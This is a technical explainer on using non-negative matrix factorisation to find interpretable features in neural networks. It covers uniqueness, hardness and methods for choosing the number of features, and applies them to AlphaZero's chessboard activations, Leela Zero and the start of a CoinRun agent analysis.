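Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, work out the general case. Geometrically, the feature vectors are the edges of a cone that has to contain all the data and stay inside the region where every coordinate is non-negative. If all the data are strictly positive, there is room to move the edges and the factorisation is never unique. They prove that it is unique, apart from scale and order, when the data obey three rules:

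- Every data point is a non-negative sum of the parts.
- Each part has a pixel of its own, which no other part uses.
- The data include every possible combination of the parts.

For activations, channels take the place of pixels. In the worked example, only f₁ uses channel 1 and only f₂ uses channel 2, so both sets of squares satisfy the pixel rule. The ambiguous squares break the combination rule because none of them has a bishop attack without a rook attack.

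Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on 256 drawings of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's program recovered all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso, which is the same in every drawing, appeared in several of the limb features. A channel that is active on nearly every square could similarly leave faint copies of itself in several of AlphaZero's features.

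AlphaZero's activations probably don't meet these conditions. The rules of chess exclude many combinations of features, and each feature is unlikely to have its own channel in a network where some channels respond to two unrelated patterns. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and later work has weakened them.

The weaker requirement is called the sufficiently scattered condition. Applied to the coefficients, it requires every feature to be absent from some rows, and the rows to mix the remaining features in varied enough proportions. With three or more features, none has to occur alone. For example, three features satisfy the condition if the data contain every pair of them in the ratios 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, even though every row is a mixture. With only two features, each must still occur alone in some row.

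An exact factorisation is unique if the coefficients and the feature vectors are both sufficiently scattered and K equals the rank of the matrix, the number of independent directions in the data. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), both matrices are unlikely to be sufficiently scattered in practice. The coefficients typically are, because they contain many zeros, but in many applications the feature vectors are not. In AlphaZero, feature vectors that failed this condition would overlap in too many channels. Few zeros in F would be a warning sign, although the theorem covers only exact factorisations and a 36-feature approximation of 256 channels is almost certainly inexact.

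Gillis reports that plain NMF usually does poorly on satellite images that record 100 to 200 wavelengths per pixel, where the aim is to recover the spectra of materials such as grass and road surface. Gillis adds that practitioners get meaningful results by imposing further requirements, such as a preference for zeros.

Choosing which requirement to add is a judgement call. In the ambiguous example, preferring zeros in the feature vectors selects f₁ and f₂, while preferring zeros in the coefficients or the narrowest cone around the data selects g₁ and g₂. Another approach assumes that every feature occurs alone on at least one row, so the feature vectors are rows of the data and fast algorithms can pick them out. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this assumption to satellite imaging, where it means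 that each material fills at least one pixel. On the ambiguous rows, these algorithms would also return g₁ and g₂, which would be wrong if the bishop and rook were the real features.

McGrath and colleagues' objective has no such extra terms, so mixed features may be one reason they could not explain most of the features in AlphaZero's later blocks.

### Hardness and random starts

An algorithm may fail to find the best factorisation even when it is unique. *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization* (Vavasis, 2007) proved that deciding whether an exact factorisation exists is NP-hard when K equals the rank of the matrix and is not fixed in advance. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) notes that several well-known references wrongly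 report this result as NP-completeness, which would also require every "yes" answer to have a proof that can be checked in polynomial time.

For a small fixed K, exact factorisation is easier in theory. With K = 2, any non-negative matrix of rank 2 has an exact factorisation, and finding one is quick. In the worked example, taking the rows with the highest and lowest ratio of channel 1 to channel 3 is enough. But real activations do not fit exactly, and finding the best approximation is hard even with two features. Colbrook posted an AI-generated proof of this in September 2026. The following month, Vandaele proved in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) that the problem remains hard when the entries are whole numbers of moderate size. Finding the best approximation is easy in general only for K = 1, because the best single direction for a non-negative matrix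 never needs negative entries.

These results mean that an analyst has no general guarantee that a run will find the best possible factorisation. They concern the worst case, however, and the proofs use artificial matrices, so they do not show that AlphaZero's activations are hard to factorise.

The result can also depend on the starting values. One of the building blocks of Vavasis's proof is an arrangement of four points that corresponds to these rows:

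(0, 2, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1, 1), (2, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 1)

With K = 3, these four rows have exactly two perfect factorisations, apart from scale and order. One uses the feature vectors (2, 0, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). The other uses (0, 2, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0). The two sets have no vector in common. Vavasis uses the choice between them to represent true or false in a logic puzzle. An algorithm finds one or the other, depending on where it starts.

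A slight change to one of the rows can leave one of these factorisations exact and give the other a small error. The inexact one is then a local minimum, meaning that no small change can improve it even though a better solution exists, and an algorithm that starts nearby will converge to it.

Starting every entry at the same value does not avoid the problem, because multiplicative updates would then correct all K features identically at every step and they would never differ. Analysts usually start from several sets of random values and keep the run with the lowest error. This protects against poor local minima, but it cannot decide between factorisations that fit equally well. Comparing the features from different runs, after matching their order and scale, can reveal such ties, and how closely the features agree can help in choosing K.

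## Choosing the number of features

The analyst has to choose K, the number of feature vectors, before running the factorisation. With K = 1, every square gets some amount of the same pattern. With K = 256, NMF can rebuild AlphaZero's activations perfectly by making each channel its own feature, but the analyst learns nothing new. The analyst can't choose a value between these extremes from the reconstruction error alone. Adding a feature never raises the lowest achievable error, because the new feature's coefficients can all be 0.

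### Merging and splitting

The worked example had three squares, attacked by a bishop, a rook and both, with the activation vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 5). Different values of K give these results:

| K | Feature vectors | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.29, 0.52, 0.81) | 5.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), among many others | 0 |

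With K = 1, NMF merges the bishop and the rook into one feature. The squares of all nine activations add up to 64, so with an error of 5.54, the merged feature accounts for 91% of the total. An analyst might call this feature "attacked square" and never learn that the network distinguishes the two pieces.

With K = 3, the error is no lower than with K = 2, and the solution is no longer unique. NMF might return the three channels, or it might return the bishop, the rook and a third feature, (2, 3, 5), for squares that both pieces attack.

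A merged feature would appear along a bishop's diagonals in some chess positions and along a rook's ranks and files in others, so its strongest examples would fall into two groups. A split pattern would produce two or more features with similar vectors, such as one for bishop attacks near the king and another for bishop attacks elsewhere. Their maps would be easier to describe if added together. A feature that fits noise would probably appear on scattered squares and disappear when the analyst repeats the factorisation on other positions.

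A feature can also look merged because the network itself combines two things in one channel, as AlphaZero seems to in channel 91. Raising K partly tests for this, because if the two patterns separate, K was too small. In CoinRun, the feature for coins also responds to a marker in the top left corner that shows the agent moving right at full speed. A larger K would probably not separate the two responses, because the CoinRun features were already close to single channels.

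Splitting is not always a fault either. Collins and colleagues raised K on photographs of elephants and got separate features for legs, torso, back and head. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, found a similar progression in gene activity from 38 leukaemia samples. Two features separated the two main types of the disease, except for two misplaced samples. Adding a third feature divided one type into its known B-cell and T-cell forms. Adding a fourth produced another reproducible group, but its biological meaning was unclear. Without the medical labels, the factorisation would not have shown that the third feature's split was more meaningful than the fourth's.

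### The values in the two game studies

McGrath and colleagues used 36 features for each of AlphaZero's 20 blocks, or 720 in all. They give no reason for the number in their 2021 paper, and in the 2022 version they leave the details of NMF to an appendix.

The number of features, K, determines how much NMF compresses the data. With 36 features, the activations contain about 7.1 times as many numbers as the two factor matrices combined. Nearly all the numbers in the factor matrices are coefficients, so this ratio is close to 256/K. The ratio doesn't measure how much information the compression loses.

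*Understanding RL Vision* analyses a 32-channel layer of a CoinRun network and varies K with the purpose. It uses 16 features to show what the layer responds to, 8 to rate how interpretable the features are, and 4 to explain a single frame of the game. The single-frame display gives each feature its own colour, so a large K would make it hard to read. Its 4 features come from attributions instead of activations, so they aren't simply a coarser version of the 16.

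Of the labels for the 16 features, three mention the left end of a platform and two mention the right end, which suggests splitting. Four offer alternatives, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which suggests merging. There may therefore be no single K that is right for every pattern in a layer, because a value large enough to split one pattern can still be too small to separate two others.

### The elbow in the reconstruction error

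The simplest way to choose K is to run NMF for a range of values, plot the error against K and look for the elbow, the point where the curve stops falling steeply. *A flexible R package for nonnegative matrix factorization* describes a version that uses an inflection point. Díaz Ledezma, Marcel and Hoffmann (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Behavioral Primitives from Sensorimotor Dynamic Functional Connectivity*, used the elbow method on data from a simulated two-armed robot. Their matrix had 253 columns, about as many as AlphaZero has channels, and they chose 25 features.

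The elbow rule works well when a few strong patterns stand out from weak noise. If a network has many features of gradually decreasing importance, the curve bends smoothly and two analysts can reasonably pick different elbows. Owen and Perry (2009) warn in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization* that a related plot used in principal component analysis can be quite unreliable. That plot slopes even when the data have no dominant directions.

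Running principal component analysis first and counting its large components is quicker, but according to *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022), that count isn't closely related to the number of non-negative features.

### Agreement between random starts

Brunet and colleagues turned NMF's dependence on its starting values into a way of choosing K. Their procedure for a given K is:

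1. Run NMF from 20 to 100 random starts.
2. In each run, assign every sample to the feature with the largest coefficient.
3. For every pair of samples, record the fraction of runs that put them in the same group. If the runs agree, every fraction is 0 or 1.
4. Build a tree that joins the most similar samples first, using these fractions as similarities.
5. Calculate the correlation between the distances in the tree and the original distances (1 minus each fraction). This is the cophenetic correlation, which is 1 when all runs agree.

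They then choose a K at which the correlation begins to fall. There can be more than one such K. For 34 childhood brain tumours, the groups were reproducible with 2, 3 and 5 features but not with 4 or 6. A known subtype got its own group only with 5 features, and that group contained seven of the subtype's nine samples. Someone who stopped at the first drop would have missed it.

Step 2 is a poor fit for chess. *Compact representation of temporal processes in echosounder time series via matrix decomposition* (2020) points out that assigning each observation to one group conflicts with NMF's description of it as a sum of several patterns. If a square has coefficients of 2.0 for a bishop attack and 1.9 for a rook attack, a tiny difference between runs can move it from one group to the other, and the correlation falls even though both runs found the same features. Step 3 is impractical for AlphaZero's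 full matrix because a table of all pairs of 640,000 squares would have about 410 billion entries, so an analyst would have to use a sample of squares.

*Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) found that the cophenetic correlation was erratic at higher values of K than Brunet and colleagues tried. It also reports that the drop used to choose K can be extremely small, and that plotting a wider range of K changes how steep the drop looks. Brunet and colleagues tried no K above 7 on the brain tumours, so their results give little evidence of whether the rule would work near 36.

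For AlphaZero, comparing the feature vectors directly seems better. The analyst pairs each feature from one run with its closest match in another and calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The bishop and rook vectors in the worked example have a similarity of 0.5. This method doesn't require groups and shows which features are stable, whereas the cophenetic correlation gives one number for the whole factorisation.

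Agreement between runs can't be the only criterion, however it is measured, because K = 1 would nearly always score best. A single feature puts all the squares in one group, so the runs can't disagree. Features that are stable across runs may also still be mixtures. *A computational approach for the functional classification of the epigenome* at least provides a baseline by also measuring agreement on randomised data. It uses 7 features, the smallest number at which agreement was significantly higher on the real data than on the randomised data.

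### Hiding part of the data

Measuring error on held-out examples is the standard check for overfitting in most of machine learning, but it is a poor way to choose K for AlphaZero because the error will usually keep falling as K grows. The analyst would find the feature vectors on some positions and measure the reconstruction error on others. Reconstructing a new position requires fitting new coefficients to the same activations that the error is measured against, and a larger K gives each square more coefficients to adjust. With K = 256 and one feature per channel, the error is 0 for any position.

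The feature vectors can overfit only slightly because they have few entries compared with the data, so holding out positions is a weak test of K. It is still a useful check of whether the features suit other kinds of game.

A better test hides some of the activations within a row and predicts them from the rest. One version hides entries at random across the matrix. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables by Tri-Factorizing Their Non-negative Regression Coefficient* (2026) does this by giving hidden entries a weight of 0 in the error, so they can't influence the fit. In a comparison that *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* cites, a method of this kind estimated K more accurately than the cophenetic correlation did, although only on synthetic data.

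Owen and Perry hide a whole block of the matrix instead, which allows them to use ordinary NMF algorithms. They call the method bi-cross-validation. In its simplest form, applied to AlphaZero, it would go as follows:

1. Divide the rows into two halves and the channels into two halves, which cuts the matrix into four blocks. Hide one block, with 320,000 rows and 128 channels.
2. Run NMF on the opposite block, which shares no rows or channels with the hidden one.
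3. For the hidden block's rows, fit coefficients using only the visible channels.
4. For the hidden block's channels, fit the missing feature entries using only the visible rows.
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 to predict the hidden block, and record the squared error.
6. Repeat with each of the other blocks hidden, and choose the K with the lowest total error.

The worked example shows why this can detect a K that is too small. Suppose we hide the 5 in (2, 3, 5). The opposite block contains channels 1 and 2 of the other two squares, (2, 0) and (0, 3). With K = 2, NMF finds the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The visible part of the last row, (2, 3), gives coefficients of 2 and 3, and channel 3 of the other two squares shows that both features have an entry of 1 there. The prediction is therefore 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 5, the correct value. With K = 1, NMF keeps only the stronger rook feature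 and predicts 3, for a squared error of 4. If K is too large, the additional features fit noise in the visible block, which makes the predictions worse.

Owen and Perry tested the method on simulated word counts for 3,893 abstracts, built from three topics plus background noise. Splitting the rows and columns into two or three parts each gave the best answer, K = 3. Splitting them into five parts each gave K = 4, which had a true error about 50% higher. Hiding small blocks tends to make K too large, and hiding large blocks tends to make it too small. Owen and Perry recommend two or three parts.

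Results on real data were less clear. For the answers of 3,778 students to 260 test questions, the six-step version above gave 17 features, while a variant that drops the non-negativity requirement in steps 3 and 4 gave 11. Owen and Perry also used a factorisation that allows negative numbers on gene data with 44,928 rows and 133 columns. The error curve was almost flat, with its minimum at 41 features, and they suspect that the data contain many real features. AlphaZero's activations may well be similar, in which case the method would give a wide range of acceptable values.

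Bi-cross-validation can also miss a feature that occurs in few rows or uses few channels. A feature with only one channel never improves the predictions. If that channel is hidden, the visible channels contain no information about the feature, and if it is visible, the feature has nothing to predict in the hidden block. Scattered hiding has the same weakness. This weakness would matter a lot in CoinRun, where the features were close to single channels and people could still name many of them.

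### Good predictions and readable features

None of these criteria measures whether a person can understand the features. As with principal component analysis, a closer fit can come with features that are harder to name, and this remains true when the fit is measured on hidden entries. On the students' answers, a factorisation that allowed negative numbers predicted the hidden entries better than NMF did.

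The K that predicts best can also differ from the number of patterns in the data. In one of Owen and Perry's simulations, which again allowed negative numbers, the data contained 50 equally strong patterns under noise with ten times their combined squared size. The best K was 0, because the estimated patterns were so noisy that using them increased the error. Hiding small blocks gave an average K of 42.6, close to the true 50, but the worst error of the six methods compared. The answer near 50 might still be preferable for finding a network's features, but 0 would be the right choice for denoising its activations.

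The features NMF finds can also depend on how it measures error. Brunet and colleagues found that NMF with squared error, which McGrath and colleagues used, missed a subclass of brain tumour that NMF with a different error measure detected. A missing feature therefore doesn't always mean that K was too small.

### One K for all 20 blocks

Using 36 features in every block makes the blocks easy to display side by side, but there is no reason to expect them all to need the same number. Later blocks can use information from the whole board, so they may need more features. They may also need fewer, if the network discards information once it has used it.

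McGrath and colleagues could explain fewer features in AlphaZero's late blocks than in earlier ones, and they list a wrong number of features among the possible reasons. If 36 features leave 10% of the squared activations unexplained in block 3 and 40% in block 18, the difficulty may come partly from merging. If the two shares are about equal, merging is a less likely explanation, though the 91% example shows that it remains possible. The comparison has to use shares because some blocks may have larger activations, which would produce larger errors even if the fit were equally good.

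An analyst could instead choose K separately for each block so that every block has the same unexplained share. This would remove one difference between the blocks, but those with more features would take longer to inspect and might contain more splits.

### What a sweep over K should report

A sweep runs the whole analysis at several values of K, such as 9, 18, 36, 72 and 144. For each block and each value, the most useful results to publish would be:

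- the unexplained share of the squared activations, next to that of principal component analysis as a lower limit;
- the error on hidden blocks, with the range of K that does almost as well as the best;
- the similarity of matched features across random starts and across separate samples of positions;
- the same measurements after shuffling each channel's activations among the rows, which destroys the combinations of channels but keeps each channel's values;
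- a record of which features persist, split or disappear between one K and the next.

Comparing features across different values of K would probably help most with naming them. If a feature stays nearly the same from K = 18 to K = 72, its name doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of K. If it splits into a bishop part and a rook part at K = 72, the analyst knows that the K = 18 feature combined the two.

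The sweep should also report both the number and the share of features that people can name. If they can name 22 of 36 features and 29 of 72, the share falls from 61% to 40% although they understand more of the network. Several people should name the features, without knowing K. Two of the CoinRun researchers rated the features of the same agent, trained on only 100 levels, and one found 52.5% interpretable while the other found 8.75%.

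## Coefficient maps on the chessboard and what they showed in AlphaZero

An analyst needs to see where a feature occurs before naming it. Each feature has one coefficient per square in a given position, and a coefficient map shows these 64 values on the board. McGrath and colleagues make the map by reshaping the feature's column of Ω into an 8 by 8 grid and laying it over a diagram of the position. Darker squares have larger coefficients.

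Suppose the column contains the invented values 1.8 in entry 12, 1.5 in entry 21 and 1.1 in entry 30, with 0 everywhere else. If the squares are numbered rank by rank from a1, these entries are d2, e3 and f4, which lie on a diagonal. Their numbers are nine apart because going up one rank adds 8 and going one file to the right adds 1. If the side to move has a bishop on c1, a reasonable first guess is that the feature marks squares the bishop can move to.

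Plotting programs often put the first row of a grid at the top, while a chess diagram has the first rank at the bottom, so the analyst may have to flip the map vertically. When Black is to move, the analyst must also rotate the map 180 degrees to undo the rotation in the network's input. A feature that points to the upper right of an ordinary diagram when White is to move therefore points to the lower left when Black is to move.

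### Guessing a meaning from several maps

One map fits many guesses. The shading on d2, e3 and f4 could mark a bishop's moves, any diagonal moves, or dark squares near the centre. Other positions can separate these:

- If a queen replaces the bishop on c1 and the shading stays, the feature isn't specific to bishops.
- If an enemy pawn stands on e3, a feature for moves should shade d2 and e3 but not f4.
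- If only the opponent has a bishop or queen, a feature for the player's diagonal moves should leave the board blank.

Blank maps are easy to overlook, but they rule out the guess about dark squares. The maps also need a common colour scale, because if the program makes the largest coefficient in every map black, a position where the feature is almost absent will look as striking as one where it is strong.

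The choice of positions matters too. McGrath and colleagues displayed 50 positions picked at random, which gives a fair picture of how a feature usually behaves but can miss rare features. A feature that occurs in one position out of 200 has about a 22% chance of appearing in any of the 50. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also draws features as shading on the squares, but starts from the squares where each feature is strongest. This finds good examples of rare features but can make a feature look more consistent than it is, because its weaker appearances may be unrelated to the pattern in the strongest ones.

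### How the diagonals develop

McGrath and colleagues illustrate four features from a fully trained network. Feature 26 of block 1 marks diagonal moves for the side to move, but only those of three squares or fewer towards the upper right. Feature 22 of block 3 marks the opponent's diagonal moves, which they describe in the caption as "fully developed". They conclude that the network needs several blocks to compute where pieces can move.

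The reason is that each 3 by 3 convolution carries information only one square further. A network could find the moves of a bishop on c1 like this:

1. The first convolution puts a signal on d2 because there is a bishop on the square to its lower left.
2. The second puts a signal on e3 if d2 has a signal and is empty.
3. The third puts a signal on f4 if e3 has a signal and is empty.

Steps 2 and 3 need only a subtraction and a ReLU. If s is 1 when the previous square has a signal and o is 1 when that square is occupied, then ReLU(s − o) is 1 if the previous square has a signal and is empty, and 0 otherwise. If an enemy pawn is on e3, the signal reaches e3, because the bishop can capture the pawn, but it doesn't continue to f4. AlphaZero's weights may work differently, but they can't send the signal any faster.

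The procedure also suggests why a feature might cover only one direction. To send a signal to the upper right, a filter needs a weight on the lower-left neighbour, and each of the other three diagonals needs a weight in a different corner. Leela Zero, an open-source Go network separate from the Leela that plays chess, has a similar division. In Go, a ladder is a chase in which the stones form a staircase across the board, and a single stone in its path can save the side being chased. Leela Zero has a separate internal signal for such stones in each of the four directions a ladder can run, although the rules of Go treat all directions alike.

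A block contains two convolutions, which would allow moves of two squares, not three. The third probably comes from the plain convolution that, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, precedes the blocks with shortcuts. Counting it gives:

| Part of the network | Convolutions so far | Farthest a signal can travel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolution | 1 | 1 square |
| First block with a shortcut | 3 | 3 squares |
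| Second block with a shortcut | 5 | 5 squares |
| Third block with a shortcut | 7 | 7 squares |

If "block 1" is the first block with a shortcut, its limit of three squares matches the feature exactly. Block 3 then has a limit of seven squares, which fits the description "fully developed" because the longest diagonal move on the board, from a1 to h8, is seven squares.

The paper does not number its layers consistently, however. In their study of single activations, McGrath and colleagues describe layer 1 as the result of one set of 3 by 3 filters, which could not represent a three-square move. The most likely explanation is that the labels of the NMF features start from 0, with the plain convolution as block 0.

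One of the two published features also belongs to the player and the other to the opponent, so they aren't two stages of the same calculation. Following the player's diagonal moves from block 1 to block 3 would be a more direct test. But the limit follows from the architecture and doesn't depend on these examples. McGrath and colleagues also use this limit to explain part of their probe results, in which concepts related to threats become easier to predict over the first few blocks.

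The same limit helps in interpreting the maps. In block 1, whatever causes the shading on a square must be within three squares of it, an area of at most 7 by 7. By block 3, the cause could be a piece anywhere on the board, so there are far more possible explanations.

### A count of moves and a guess at good ones

Feature 11 of block 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. If two knights and a bishop can all reach e5, e5 is darker on the map than a square only a rook can reach. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the count helps the network assess exchanges. For example, capturing a pawn with a knight is usually a mistake if the opponent can recapture and the player cannot. They also take the feature as evidence that AlphaZero's early layers take the opponent's possible moves into account.

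The label does not specify whether the count includes pieces defending a square that their own side occupies. These pieces cannot move to the square, but exchanges there depend on them. If two of the opponent's pieces defend its pawn on d5, a count of possible moves gives d5 a 0, while a count of defenders gives it a 2. The two counts agree on most empty squares, but the shading under the opponent's own pieces would distinguish them. Counting defenders would fit the suggested purpose better. It would also be simpler to compute, since the procedure described above checks whether the squares along the way are empty, but not whose piece is at the end.

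Pawns complicate this further because they move straight ahead but capture diagonally, so their contributions would fall on different squares in a count of moves than in a count of possible captures.

The fourth feature, number 22 of block 18, is the only published example from the second half of the network. Its caption reads "Potential good squares to move to?" Darker squares seem to be better destinations for the side to move. In one position the shading marks d2, where that side can capture the opponent's queen for free. McGrath and colleagues say that the feature may be involved in choosing a move.

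The hanging queen alone doesn't establish that this feature marks good moves, since a feature for valuable enemy pieces under attack would also mark d2. Positions in which the best move goes to an empty square would be more informative, because only a feature for good moves should mark that square.

It is also not obvious how the network could use such a feature, because the policy head lists each move under the square the piece leaves, whereas the feature marks the square where it arrives. According to the 2022 version of McGrath and colleagues' paper, the policy head consists of two 1 by 1 convolutions, which process each square separately. Any information about a rook's moves must therefore be in the activation vector of the rook's own square by the end of the last block.

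Suppose the player's rook on d8 can capture the queen on d2, six squares away. At most two blocks remain after block 18, and they can carry information only four squares. So the network must already have information about this capture closer to the rook, and feature 22 cannot be its only record of the move. The feature could still help with shorter moves. It could also contribute to the evaluation, because the value head ends in a linear layer that combines all 64 squares, and the chance to win a queen makes the position much better.

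### The features nobody could name

The team put all 720 features online, with maps for the same kind of random sample of 50 positions. Looking at each of the 36,000 maps for ten seconds would take 100 hours.

Most features in the later blocks remain unexplained. In an article on the chess site ChessBase, McGrath called the search for their meanings "an interesting puzzle". He said that some become clear with a little thought, but that there are "loads of factors we don't understand yet", and he hoped readers would explain more of them. Chess players can help without knowing about neural networks, since the maps look like ordinary chess diagrams with shaded squares.

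McGrath and colleagues chose the four published examples themselves, and three of the four come from blocks 1 and 3. The examples show that NMF can find readable features in AlphaZero, but not how common such features are. The team reports that its interpretations hold in most of the 50 positions, but would call an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test.

Outsiders can check a guess about a feature against the released maps, but they can't test it on a new position. That would require new activations from AlphaZero, and according to the 2022 version, sharing its code and weights would be "technically infeasible at present". They can therefore tell whether feature 11 counts moves or defenders only if the 50 positions happen to include an arrangement of pieces that distinguishes the two.

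The features may also be partly specific to one training run. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero several times from different random starting weights. On Black's third move in the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening, two of the four networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two gave it less than 10% and favoured a different reply. Features such as the diagonals probably recur, because every network has to compute how bishops move, but features closer to the choice of a move might differ more. The team repeated its probes on a second network, but the NMF examples in the paper come from only one.

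McGrath and colleagues offer three possible reasons why a feature can't be interpreted:

- The number of features may be wrong.
- The activations at a square may not describe that square.
- The feature may be too complex to understand without reference to earlier blocks.

An example of the third would be a feature that marks squares from which a knight could attack two pieces at once if the opponent's bishop were not guarding the square. Its map would shade an empty square with nothing remarkable nearby. To recognise the pattern, a reader would have to know that the feature combines knight moves, valuable targets and the bishop's diagonals, all of which might be separate features in earlier blocks. Looking at more maps may not help much, because the reader would still have to think of the combination.

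All three explanations could account for the concentration of failures in later blocks. Later blocks may need a different number of features, they have had more opportunities to move information around, and they can build on everything computed before them. The pattern therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, and more than one may apply. A sweep over K would test the first. The second is easier to examine in a network whose weights are public.

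### Does a square's activation vector describe that square?

A coefficient map is useful only if the activations at a square, such as e4, relate to that square. McGrath and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The architecture encourages this correspondence because every layer has the same 8 by 8 shape as the board and skip connections copy activations to the same square in the next block. But the network could still store a fact about e4 on e5, or a fact about the whole position on any square, as long as later layers can use it.

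Leela Zero is a good test case because its design is similar to AlphaZero's. Its strongest version has 40 blocks with 256 channels each, and every block has two 3 by 3 convolutions, a shortcut and a final ReLU. Each channel is a 19 by 19 grid, the size of a Go board. The weights are public, so researchers can see directly which activations the policy and value heads use.

Leela Zero mostly keeps information in the same place from layer to layer. One test feeds an earlier layer's activations directly into the policy head, which was trained only on the last layer's activations. If the network moved information around between layers, the output should be meaningless, but the shape of the position is recognisable from the start. On two example boards, the most prominent points at layer 10 are already roughly the network's final top moves, though the output closely matches the final move probabilities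 only after layer 30.

There are two clear exceptions, both for information that has no natural place on the board.

The first is passing, which a Go player may do instead of placing a stone. The network has to give passing a probability even though it doesn't belong to any point. Leela Zero stores most of the information about passing along the top edge. Its policy head first combines the 256 channels into two grids. One has the candidate moves at their proper points, while the other has them one row too low, which leaves its top row free for information about passing. The same shift exists in the channels that feed these grids. Channel 166 highlights good moves, and channel 24 shows nearly the same pattern one row down.

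In a coefficient map based on channel 24, the shading would appear just below the good moves, so a reader might reject the correct interpretation because it seemed to fail in every position. NMF can't correct the shift, since each row of its matrix contains the activations of a single point. The activation of channel 166 at one point and that of channel 24 at the point below represent the same move but are in different rows, so NMF would probably need two features for one idea.

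The second exception is the evaluation of the whole position. Leela Zero's value head computes 256 intermediate numbers, of which 6 raise the final evaluation, 49 lower it and the others have almost no effect. The 6 depend on points arranged like the squares of one colour on a chessboard, and the 49 on a similar pattern shifted by one column. It is unclear why the network does this. Checkerboard patterns are a known side effect of some image networks, but Leela Zero has none of the usual causes, such as filters that skip positions.

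If AlphaZero did something similar, the map would be especially easy to misread. A Go player would notice at once that a checkerboard pattern has nothing to do with the stones. But on a chessboard, a feature that shades only the light squares looks like a real chess concept, since a bishop always stays on one colour and players often speak of weak light squares. A reader could easily name the feature after a bishop when it represented who was winning.

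These patterns also affect Leela Zero's play. Its policy head gives some weight to the third row from the bottom when it calculates the probability of passing, which suggests that good moves in that row should make a pass more likely. Researchers tested this with four versions of an artificial position that are equivalent under the symmetries of Go. The pass probability was two to three times as high in the version with the good moves in that row as in the others. The preferred moves were otherwise essentially the same.

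AlphaZero's chess network probably doesn't use the edge in the same way. Chess players can't pass, so the network doesn't need to store information about passing. The edge is also more valuable in chess, where it makes up 44% of the squares, compared with 20% of the points in Go. Leela Zero can shift its moves by a row only because the last layer of its policy head connects every point to every move and can shift them back. AlphaZero's policy head has no such layer, so the information it needs for a move has to be on the square that the piece leaves, at least by the last block.

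This argument doesn't apply to AlphaZero's value head, which can use information from any square, so information about who is winning could be spread over the board in a checkerboard or any other pattern. Earlier blocks also have more freedom than the last one, since later blocks can move information back by a few squares. Broken alignment is a plausible explanation for some of AlphaZero's unreadable features, especially those that concern the evaluation. Leela Zero shows that alignment can break in a network of this kind, but doesn't establish that it does in AlphaZero.

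An analyst could average a feature's maps over thousands of positions and look for a fixed pattern, such as an edge or a checkerboard, that becomes darker or lighter as a whole. If its overall darkness varies with the value head's output, the feature probably represents the evaluation. The analyst could also shift each map one square in every direction to see whether a proposed meaning fits better. Neither check requires a new factorisation, but reliable averages need more than the 50 released positions, and the comparison with the evaluation needs the network's outputs.

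### NMF in the 2022 version

In the journal version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues shorten the discussion of NMF to a single paragraph, describe it as "a first step toward unsupervised concept discovery" and leave the details to the supplement. They count the readable features as further support for their main conclusion that AlphaZero represents concepts people can understand. This seems fair for the early blocks, because the factorisation produced the diagonals and the count of moves without anyone specifying them in advance. The maps add little support for the later blocks, where the interpretation of the main example is still uncertain.

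Probe accuracy also levels off after about block 10, so the team concludes that understanding the later blocks will require new techniques for finding concepts. NMF was a candidate, but people still have to recognise the features it returns from the maps, and they know much the same chess concepts as the people who chose the probes' targets.

The team had suggested that the later blocks might mainly select moves. If so, many of their maps should resemble feature 22 of block 18, with shading on sensible moves, and chess players should recognise them fairly easily. Most of the features remain unexplained, which is some evidence that the later blocks also compute something else. This evidence is weak, because a network could select moves through many intermediate quantities that do not resemble a list of good squares, and because 36 may be the wrong number of features for those blocks.

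## Factorising attributions in the video game CoinRun

Features are easier to name in CoinRun than in chess, because most things on the screen are objects with obvious names. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the arrangement of platforms, boxes, buzzsaws and moving enemies varies.

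At each timestep the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with its character in the centre. A single image doesn't show how fast the character is moving, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner. The shade of the left square gives the horizontal velocity, from black (left at full speed) to white (right at full speed). The right square does the same for vertical velocity.

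In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published an analysis of a CoinRun agent that they had trained for about 2 billion timesteps. Its network has five convolutional layers, named 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a, followed by three fully connected ones. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, and a value, which estimates future reward, discounted by 0.1% per timestep. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level. A coin that the agent was certain to reach in 100 timesteps would give a value of about 0.90. The agent fails about one level in 200.

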